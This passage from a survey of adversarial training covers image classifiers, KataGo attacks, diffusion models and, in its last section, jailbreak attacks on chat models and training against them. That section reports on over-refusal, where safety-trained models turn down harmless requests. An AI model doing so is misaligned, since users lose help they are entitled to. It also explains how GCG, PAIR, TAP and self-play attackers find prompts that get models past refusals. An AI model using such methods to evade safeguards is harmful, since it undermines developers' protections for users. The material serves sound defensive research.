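All of these methods are vulnerable to an attacker who combines changes. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use, for example, 40% of the allowed rotation and 60% of the allowed ℓ∞ change on the same picture. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of change fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and an MNIST network's fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They had predicted this from linear classifiers, for which mixing two such changes never does more damage than the worse of the two alone, though this does not hold for rotations.

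### A perceptual measure of distance

A list of kinds of change may never cover every change that leaves a picture looking the same to people. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to define S by appearance instead. They measured the distance between two pictures with LPIPS, which passes both through a neural network and compares the activations. Pictures altered by small warps, colour shifts or faint noise can all be close to the original by this measure. Perceptual adversarial training runs the usual min-max procedure with a limit on LPIPS distance instead of ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

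On MultiRobustBench, perceptual training and a refinement of it had the two best worst-case scores, 3.0 and 3.3, and perceptual training did best of all 16 networks against StAdv. But both networks still failed almost completely under at least one attack, and their clean accuracy was only about 72%, among the lowest on the list. LPIPS is itself a neural network's estimate of what people see, so it can assign a large distance to a harmless change, which then stays outside S.

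### Updating a deployed model

A developer can retrain a model as new attacks appear instead of trying to anticipate every attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied this approach under the name continual robust training. In their main test, they first trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 changes, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks one after another, updating the network each time with ten passes through the data.

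Updating the network on only the newest attack made it less robust to earlier ones. Before the first update, it had 69.7% accuracy against ℓ2 changes and 2.1% against StAdv. Training on StAdv alone raised its StAdv accuracy to 54.5% but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy to 45.5%. After two more updates, each on the newest attack only, its StAdv accuracy fell to 3.9%.

To reduce this, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores for the labels. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but it uses the straight-line distance between scores instead of comparing probabilities. They justified it with a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. This difference is at most a constant times the sum of the average score movements that the two attacks can cause, plus a term for sampling error. Training on one attack with the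 penalty shrinks only that attack's part of the sum, so the bound gives no guarantee for an unseen attack, and whether the penalty helps there has to be tested by experiment.

A network trained only on ℓ2 changes, but with a strong penalty, reached 48.2% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, and training took about twice as long. Updating the network on StAdv then lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 changes by 7.6 points, compared with 24 without the penalty. Over the broader set of twelve attacks, however, a weaker version of the penalty raised worst-case accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

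The updating method with the highest average accuracy over the four attacks used the penalty and picked one known attack for each batch, favouring those the network currently handled badly. It reached 34.9% accuracy against the worst of the four after about 27 hours of total training. Updating with the worst-of-several strategy and no penalty took about as long and reached 36.0%. Training from scratch with the worst-of-several strategy took 61 hours and reached 37.4%, but its average accuracy over the four was lower. On two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating. Updating also leaves the model exposed to a newly found attack until the developer learns of it and retrains.

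### Architecture, pre-training and loss

Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which starting points transfer robustness best. The study fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, using either plain adversarial training or TRADES, under three training schedules. It always trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255, then tested on 23 perturbation types.

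The 23 types are less varied than that number suggests. Twelve are the four AutoAttack methods, each applied under three measures of how much an image has changed. They are four ways to search each of three sets of allowed changes, and the networks had trained on one of those sets. The other eleven are ordinary image faults that no attacker has optimised, including snow, noise, JPEG compression and three kinds of blur. Random blur is a much easier test than the fog that Kang and colleagues adjusted to fool the network.

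The results are encouraging, subject to those limits. The best configuration was a large convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole picture), pre-trained with labels on about 22,000 ImageNet categories and fine-tuned with TRADES. It averaged about 66% accuracy over all datasets and groups of perturbations, including unaltered pictures. On two of the datasets, the best configuration exceeded 80% in every group. Large networks did better than small ones here, unlike in MultiRobustBench, possibly because pre-training had given them features they could not have learned from a small dataset.

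TRADES beat plain adversarial training overall, and its lead grew with network size. Starting from an adversarially trained network worked best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer, but after 50 full passes the best such network ranked only ninth. Networks that did well on one group of perturbations also tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This fits the idea that good general features help against many kinds of change, but the correlation might be weaker if the test included optimised warps and weather.

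### Purifying the input

Purification cleans the picture before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The purifier is usually a generative model, often a diffusion model, trained on pictures of the same kind. The defender adds noise to mask the perturbation, and the model removes the noise along with what remains of the perturbation. Because the purifier never trains on attacks, it can't overfit to a particular set S. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* that purifiers generalise better to unseen attacks than adversarial training does.

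Lin and colleagues also note that a purifier trained on one dataset often works badly on pictures from another, so it depends on known data instead of known attacks. Their alternative needs no trained model. It shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation look more like ordinary random noise, and fits a compressed description to the small version. It then restores the full size in stages, with an extra loss term that discourages the fit from reintroducing the perturbation. They report an average improvement in robust accuracy of about 26% over adversarial training, across several measures of perturbation size.

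Purification is hard to test, and its scores depend on how well the attack handles the purifier. Generative purifiers use random noise and long chains of computation, two of the sources of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues exploited in 2018. Lin and colleagues' method runs an optimisation for every picture. They argue that its lack of fixed parameters makes it harder to attack, but an attack can fail for that reason even when harmful inputs exist. MultiRobustBench excludes defences with random steps or an optimisation loop because its attacks may give inaccurate results on them. Scores for purifiers and adversarially trained networks therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Purification also adds computation to every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds it only before deployment.

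### Adversarial training in Go

In the board game Go, every attack consists of legal moves, so an attacker cannot use larger changes or new kinds of change. If a defended program still loses to a weak opponent, the opponent must have searched the same set of moves better than the attacks used in training did.

Go programs are far stronger than people on average, but in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The opponent played badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not detect the danger to this group until the opponent captured it. Human players learned to carry out this cyclic attack and could easily teach novices to defend against it.

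*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The attackers could run the network of the Go program KataGo on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients. Each attacker learned by playing many games against a frozen copy of the defended program. KataGo chooses its moves by looking ahead, and it plays more strongly when it examines more positions, called visits, per move. It is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

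KataGo's developer had already tried adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of the games KataGo played against itself, at first 0.08%, started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. Another attacker used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to the training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another successful cyclic attacker.

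Training on hand-picked positions covers only the attacks that someone has collected. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated both attack and defence over nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new defender. The defenders soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker they had just trained on, and they kept beating the earlier ones. But the attackers kept finding variants of the cyclic attack that differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle, but the defenders' skill did not carry over smoothly from one to the next.

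The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks build up a view of the board from small patches. The new program played at the level of top human professionals when it searched deeply. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
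|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

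The separately trained attacker is the fairest test of the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker and never trained against the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, though that still meant about 1,400 days on a single data-centre chip. Its results also show that the defence helped somewhat. Against the original KataGo, an attacker that won at shallow search soon learned to win at deep search too. Against the defended version, the attacker's progress stalled, and it won 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

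The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games, at 512 visits, to the original attacker, which had not trained against it, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

They found that it takes little computation to defend against any fixed attack but a lot to find new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might therefore protect against unseen ones, but finding attacks would first have to take much less computation. They suggest letting the attacker perturb the program's internal activations instead of playing out whole games. Another option is to train against a population of different opponents, which might discover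 strategies like the cyclic attack without a dedicated attacker.

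## Adversarial training of diffusion image generators

Diffusion models can generate extra training images for a classifier or remove adversarial perturbations from attacked images. Developers can also train a diffusion model itself on worst-case inputs. An image generator does not predict a label that an attacker could flip, so the attack tries to increase the network's noise-prediction error.

### Perturbing a noisy image

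In ordinary training, the developer takes a real picture x₀, draws random Gaussian noise ε and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Work on diffusion models uses ε for this noise, so η denotes the size limit below. From the first time step t to the last, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so xₜ changes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network takes xₜ and t and outputs ε_θ(xₜ, t), a prediction of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between this prediction and ε.

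When an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to xₜ, the noise that the network should predict also changes. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.0. If δ = 0.06, the value becomes 1.06, and the noise that would turn 0.5 into 1.06 is 1.1. If the network still predicts 1, the implied original value is (1.06 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.575, so the perturbation has been treated as part of the picture. In general, the correct prediction is ε + δ/√(1 − ᾱₜ).

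### The gap between training and sampling

*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses such perturbations to improve picture quality, not to resist an attacker. In training, every noisy image is made from a real picture. During generation, the input at each step is the image the previous step produced. That image is slightly wrong, because the noise predictions are imperfect and the sampler (the rule for moving from one intermediate image to the next) takes finite steps along what should be a smooth path. The network therefore works on images unlike those it trained on, and its errors can accumulate. Language models have a similar problem, known as exposure bias, because they train on existing text but generate from their own earlier words.

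Fixing this by training on the model's own intermediate images would take a lot of computation, because they would have to be produced throughout training. Wang and colleagues assume only that the distribution of these images is close to the one used in training. They then minimise the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training one, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. They prove that if this worst-case loss is at most η₀ at every step, and the starting noise is also within η₀ of the correct distribution, then the distribution of finished pictures is within η₀ of the real one. In their bound for ordinary training, the errors of all the steps add up instead.

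Searching over whole distributions is impractical. However, drawing from a shifted distribution amounts to adding some δ to each ordinary noisy image, and Wang and colleagues show that this δ is probably small. They don't know which δ it is, so they train on the worst one within a limit:

min_θ Σₜ E[ max_‖δ‖≤η ‖ ε_θ(xₜ + δ, t) − ε − δ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) ‖² ]

The objective has the same form as the one from Mądry and colleagues, with the clean picture x₀ in place of the label. To see this, write the ordinary loss as a function of the noisy image:

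ℓ(xₜ, x₀) = ‖ ε_θ(xₜ, t) − (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) ‖²

The fraction is the noise that separates xₜ from x₀. The attacker replaces xₜ with xₜ + δ to maximise ℓ and keeps x₀ fixed, just as an attack on a classifier changes the picture but not the label. The proof doesn't fully carry over to this objective, because δ is probably within the limit but not guaranteed to be.

To save computation, Wang and colleagues use the free method of Shafahi and colleagues, which updates the perturbation δ and the parameters from the same backward pass. For each batch, δ starts at zero and takes three or five steps of fixed ℓ2 length along the gradient. This was 2.6 times faster than three-step PGD with the same number of parameter updates, and gave similar or better images.

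### Picture quality by number of sampling steps

The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one pre-trained model in three ways, with the same number of updates each: ordinary training, an earlier method that adds random Gaussian perturbations without correcting the target, and adversarial training. The table shows FID on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures for two samplers, IDDPM and DPM-Solver.

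| Sampling steps | IDDPM, ordinary | IDDPM, random | IDDPM, adversarial | DPM-Solver, ordinary | DPM-Solver, random | DPM-Solver, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 45.7 | 27.8 | 32.4 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 4.1 |

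Adversarial training helps most with five or ten sampling steps. This fits the explanation, since a sampler that takes fewer, longer steps makes larger errors. With DPM-Solver, the benefit disappears by 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, it persisted at higher step counts with some samplers, and at 200 IDDPM steps adversarial training still lowered FID from 3.0 to 2.5. FID measures only the finished images, so these results support the explanation indirectly.

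Image quality also suffers if the perturbation is too small or too large. On CIFAR-10 with five IDDPM steps, the best of three attack step sizes gave an FID of 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (36.9). A smaller step size gave 51.7 and a larger one gave 63.7.

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to consistency models, which turn a noisy image into a finished picture in one or a few steps. These models learn to give the same output for neighbouring points on a path from noise to picture. An existing diffusion model estimates one of the two points, with some error, and the attacker perturbs that point. For a text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion, adversarial training lowered FID from 25.4 to 23.3 with one step and from 12.6 to 10.7 with eight. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before, or slightly better.

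### Why a denoiser should not be invariant

TRADES trains a classifier for invariance, meaning that its output should stay the same when the input is perturbed. In *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (2025), Briglia, Mirza and colleagues argue that diffusion models need equivariance instead, meaning that the output should shift along with the input. They published a later version as *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026). When they trained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model for invariance, its FID was 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training. This may be because, as in the one-pixel example above, a denoiser that ignores a change in its input leaves that change in the picture.

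Their loss resembles TRADES, with a correction for the shift:

‖ ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε ‖² + λₜ · ‖ ε_θ(x′ₜ, t) − [ε_θ(xₜ, t) + δ] ‖²

Here x′ₜ is the noisy image after the attacker has changed the noise from ε to ε + δ. Because δ now changes the noise rather than the image, the formula doesn't need to divide by √(1 − ᾱₜ). The second term compares the network's perturbed prediction with its unperturbed one, which makes predictions vary smoothly between neighbouring images. Wang and colleagues instead compare the perturbed prediction with the true noise.

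The attack takes one FGSM step from a random start, and the limit on the perturbation's size shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. It looks for the perturbation δ that changes the network's output most, although a correct output should also change by δ. The attack and the training therefore optimise slightly different quantities, so the method is not strictly a min-max problem with a single loss.

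### Training on corrupted pictures

Briglia and colleagues mainly wanted to train on flawed data. They added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training pictures and gave the algorithm no information about which pictures were noisy or how much noise they had. The table shows FID measured against clean pictures. The noise level is the standard deviation of the added noise. For comparison, CIFAR-10's own pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

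| Training pictures | Noise level | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | None | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.2 | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | None | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.2 | 95.9 | 44.3 |

An ordinary diffusion model learns to reproduce the noise in its training images. An adversarially trained model leaves out most of that noise, but it also removes fine detail and background clutter. Briglia and colleagues describe the loss of quality on clean data as slight, yet FID rises about fourfold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold on the other two datasets. They compare this loss to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in classifiers. A developer with clean data would have little reason to use adversarial training for picture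 quality alone.

The direction of the perturbation matters, as it did for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, random perturbations gave an FID of 79.2 at noise level 0.1, worse than ordinary training, and 68.0 at noise level 0.2. Computing adversarial perturbations made training take about 2.5 times as long as usual.

Briglia and colleagues also tested the models with attacks that perturb the intermediate images during sampling. When a one-step attack changed half of the 1,000 sampling steps, FID was 131.7 for the ordinary model and 52.0 for the adversarially trained one. Attacks with 20 PGD steps, including a version that averaged gradients over random draws, were only slightly stronger. These attacks require access to the sampler's internals, and Briglia and colleagues present them as a way to analyse the model, not as a practical threat. Despite the title of their paper, Wang and colleagues did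 not show that their models resist attacks.

Two other reported benefits are harder to interpret. The adversarially trained model produced fewer near-copies of its training pictures, which may partly be because it smooths away detail. It also performed better with fewer sampling steps, scoring an FID of 37.9 at 300 steps, compared with 224.4 for the ordinary model. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the study by Wang and colleagues scored about 37 with only five steps, so the ordinary model in this comparison seems unusually sensitive to a reduction in steps.

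### Discriminator losses

Some developers add a GAN-style loss to a diffusion model and also call this adversarial training. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ADT*, use one to address the same gap between training and sampling. They run the sampler during training, and a second network, the discriminator, judges the finished pictures. Their basic objective is

min_θ max_φ E[log D_φ(x)] + E[log(1 − D_φ(x̂))]

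where x is a real picture, x̂ is a generated one and D_φ is the discriminator's estimate that a picture is real. This is also a min-max problem, but the inner player is different. Instead of choosing a new δ for each input, the inner maximisation adjusts the parameters φ of a network that judges every picture and keeps learning throughout training.

Adversarial training can also add fine detail to pictures, whereas the perturbation training of Briglia and colleagues made them smoother. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, added a discriminator loss to models that generate pixels directly, whose pictures lacked fine texture. They kept the original diffusion loss and applied the new one only at time steps where the noise was not too heavy. For a model called DeCo, FID fell to 28.6, compared with 33.3 after the same amount of fine-tuning without the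 discriminator. The share of the pictures' spectral power in the finest detail rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, and the overall spectrum came close to that of real photographs.

Lin and colleagues found no comparable improvement in two latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed description that a separate decoder turns into pixels. They attribute much of the difference to the decoder, which makes fine detail much less sensitive to changes in the model's output.

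### Making pictures with a robust classifier

An adversarially trained classifier can generate pictures without any generative model. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with PGD. To make a picture of a given class, they proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the pixel values of that class's training pictures, and draw a random starting image from it.
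2. Use PGD to change the image so that the classifier's loss for the chosen class falls, within an ℓ2 limit around the starting image.

Tiny, meaningless changes to an image are enough to raise an ordinary classifier's score for a class, but searching for changes that raise a robust classifier's score adds recognisable features of that class. The robust classifier could also fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen a small picture or turn a rough sketch into a realistic animal.

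On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues report a higher Inception Score than that of BigGAN, then a leading generator (259.0 compared with 233.1), but a much worse FID (36.0 compared with 7.4). The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, the pictures probably also raise the confidence of the classifier that computes the Inception Score. FID is therefore the better guide to how the method compares with BigGAN.

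Still, the classifier was trained only to label pictures robustly, and it labelled just 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that robust training forces a classifier to rely on features that people can see. If small changes can't alter its predictions much, then a large change in a class score requires a visible change in the picture. This fits the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, in which a robust classifier must ignore the many weak features. It may also explain why attacks on the best CIFAR-10 networks sometimes produced pictures that people assigned to the wrong class.

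An adversarially trained classifier can still rely on the wrong visible features. When Santurkar and colleagues used ℓ∞ perturbations to train a classifier only to tell horses from zebras, it did not produce meaningful translations between the two. They suggest that on such simple tasks a classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal. A version trained with ℓ2 perturbations worked better and added or removed stripes.

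## Language models trained on adversarial prompts

Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers could use adversarial training against jailbreaks by finding them and training the model to refuse those too, but the method of Mądry and colleagues relies on features of image classification that text lacks.

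An attacker who writes text has to swap whole tokens, so the gradient is at best a rough guide to which swap will help. The search space is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

A picture can be changed slightly in any direction without changing the right answer, but a prompt has no such safe region around it. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, while a jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request behind it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests for jailbreaks, therefore treats attacks on chat models as a separate problem from attacks on classifiers. Attacks on classifiers make limited changes that preserve meaning, and training against them makes the model's output smoother. Attacks on chat models may use any input, and training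 against them restricts what the model will output.

Failure is also harder to define, since a model can give the same dangerous help in countless wordings. A model can look robust by refusing every prompt, which gives it an attack success rate of zero, because that rate does not measure lost usefulness. The usual measure for image classifiers, accuracy, does reveal a similar shortcut, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label gets only 10% on CIFAR-10.

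### The objective for text

The attacker usually starts from a harmful request and a target t, the opening words of an answer that complies. The search is for the prompt that makes those words most likely:

x* = argmax_x∈S log p_θ(t | x)

Here p_θ(t | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ continues the prompt x with t. S contains the prompts the attacker may use, such as the request followed by any 20 tokens. The opening words stand in for harm because an attacker can compute the probability of a fixed string and its gradient, but has no such formula for whether a whole answer is harmful. A separate judge, often another language model, decides that afterwards.

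The defender trains on the prompts that the attacker finds:

min_θ E[ −log p_θ(r | x*) − log(1 − p_θ(t | x*)) ] + E[ −log p_θ(y | x) ]

The first term pulls the model towards a safe answer r, such as a refusal. The second pushes it away from the harmful opening t. The last is the ordinary loss on normal prompts x with good answers y, included to keep the model useful.

If the harmful opening has a probability of 0.9, the second term is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the probability is 0.01, the term is about 0.01. With no other term in the loss, a model could keep this one low by giving the same harmful answer with a different first sentence. The first term prevents this by specifying where the probability should go instead.

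The second term forms a true min-max problem, because the prompt that makes t most likely also maximises −log(1 − p). The first term does not, since the prompt most likely to produce t need not be the one least likely to produce a refusal. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first and last terms, with a weight to balance them. Its attacker and defender therefore optimise different quantities, so Danskin's theorem does not directly justify the training step.

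### People as the attacker

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, hired people to search for inputs that made their system fail. The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character gets hurt. One language model proposed continuations, and a smaller one, with 304 million parameters, filtered out those it classified as containing an injury. A failure was any continuation with an injury that the classifier let through. These attackers could write whatever they liked, and other people then checked whether the text contained an injury.

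The training had three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to contain one. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with the help of a tool, which gave 4,904 more. The tool used gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the score, and suggested replacements that would lower it.

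With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier, compared with 20 minutes without it. After all three rounds of adversarial training, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without. Training thus roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but contractors could still find one in under an hour on average.

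On ordinary stories, the original classifier left almost no room for improvement. It missed two of 2,447 new continuations that contained an injury, and the final classifier also missed two. These counts are too small to tell the classifiers apart, and without the attacks both classifiers would have looked equally good.

The remaining failures were mostly milder. In the worst of ten sampled stories that fooled the original classifier, a character has only one hand left. In the worst of ten that fooled the final one, the text merely implies that someone's father had died earlier. However, members of the research team used other tricks to get direct injuries past the final classifier, so the milder failures partly reflect how the contractors worked. Stories that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that training had left old weaknesses in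 place rather than created new ones.

### Automated token search

People are too slow to attack a model at every training step. The best-known automated method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, tries them and keeps the best. Even this takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a data-centre chip when the target has 7 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues made training against it affordable with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes. The idea comes from the free adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues. Each update works as follows:

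1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model with the three losses above.

After every 50 updates, a fifth of the pool restarts from scratch, which keeps the attacks varied. The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 prompts drawn would have taken more than 1,300 chip-hours. Attacking embeddings or latent activations instead reduces the compute needed for training much further.

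The table shows the share of attempts in which each attack produced harmful behaviour on HarmBench. Zephyr comes from the same base model as the R2D2 model but had no safety training. Llama 2 Chat had several rounds of safety training against human-written attacks. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write prompts in ordinary English and revise them based on the replies. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and evolves them.

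| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Among the compared models with built-in defences, R2D2 gave the best protection against GCG, but it barely helped against TAP, which uses fluent prompts. Llama 2 Chat, by contrast, had much better protection against fluent prompts than against GCG.

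White-box GCG did much worse against R2D2 than the black-box attacks PAIR and TAP did. This may be because PAIR and TAP search a different set of prompts, which training never covered. Athalye and colleagues list the same pattern as a sign of masked gradients, but that explanation fits less well, because GCG prompts made on other models and transferred to R2D2 never worked. If the gradients had only been hidden, some of these prompts should have succeeded.

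The protection also failed on some requests that used no attack. HarmBench has 100 behaviours that come with background text, such as a voter's profile for a personalised piece of misinformation. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these when asked plainly, compared with 1% of short requests without background text. Zephyr complied with 86% of the requests with background text, so training helped here too, but much less.

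### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests. The prompt alone often doesn't show whether a request is harmless. Someone writing security software and someone writing ransomware may both ask for the same encryption function. Mazeika and colleagues tried to keep such requests out of HarmBench because few developers would want a model to refuse them. This makes an attack success rate easier to interpret, but leaves out many of the requests that a heavily trained model is most likely to refuse wrongly.

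Researchers often check usefulness with a general conversation test instead. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on one such test, MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat model built on the same base. Fu and colleagues also found a loss of quality after adversarial training, although their models still did about as well as or better than an older OpenAI model in head-to-head comparisons. Neither test focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model could do well on both and still refuse to say which household chemicals are unsafe to mix.

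Ziegler and colleagues set their filter to reject any continuation with more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and found that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, preferring them 49% of the time, because the system could replace a rejected sentence with another. A person whose question an assistant refuses has no equally good question to ask instead, so the same strictness would reduce an assistant's usefulness much more.

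### Attackers that learn alongside the defender

GCG starts a new search for each request, whereas a language model trained to attack can reuse what worked before. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. A classifier for toxic language supplied the scores, and the target model stayed fixed. This training needs only scores, not a gradient through the text, so the attacker can write fluent prompts of any length.

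More recent methods train the attacker and the defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful request, then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten version. The game between the two roles is zero-sum. The rewritten prompt must still count as harmful according to a safety classifier. Like the perturbation set S, this rule limits what the attacker can do. Without it, the attacker could drift towards requests that the defender ought to answer. *MAGIC* (2026) also frames safety training as a game in which attacker and defender evolve together.

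*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both the attacker and the defender with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Suppose an attacker writes four prompts for one request and only the last succeeds, so the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The last prompt scores 0.75 above the average of 0.25, so training makes it more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the attacker gets no training signal.

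A strong defender can therefore halt the process. *Learning to Attack and Defend* addresses this in two ways. It first trains the attacker on a graded series of tasks, so that the defender does not dominate from the start. It also gives both sides several finer-grained scores, including the defender's usefulness and safety, instead of a single verdict of success or failure.

Training the attacker and defender together keeps the attacks changing, unlike training on a fixed set of jailbreaks. However, self-play can leave both sides with the same blind spots, as in Go. Because the same classifier scores both sides, they may also settle on prompts and answers that it scores incorrectly. A high success rate for the defender during self-play is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

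### Short training attacks against longer ones

Longer attack prompts tend to succeed more often, but they also take longer to find. Fu and colleagues asked how long the attacks used in training need to be. They first studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer and no nonlinear operations. It receives N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the answer to a new case. The attacker adds M further examples and perturbs them within a size limit. Fu and colleagues proved that the error under attack stays below a bound whose attack-dependent part is proportional to

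N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of perturbed examples in training and in the later attack. If the later attack becomes four times as long, M_test² grows sixteenfold. Doubling M_train also raises M_train⁴ sixteenfold and cancels this. The necessary training length therefore grows only with the square root of the attack's length.

They then trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. For Vicuna 7B, this took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens. On all five models, GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train. These correlations support the general pattern but not the exact square root, because many other formulas that grow with the attack's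 length and shrink with the training length would also correlate well.

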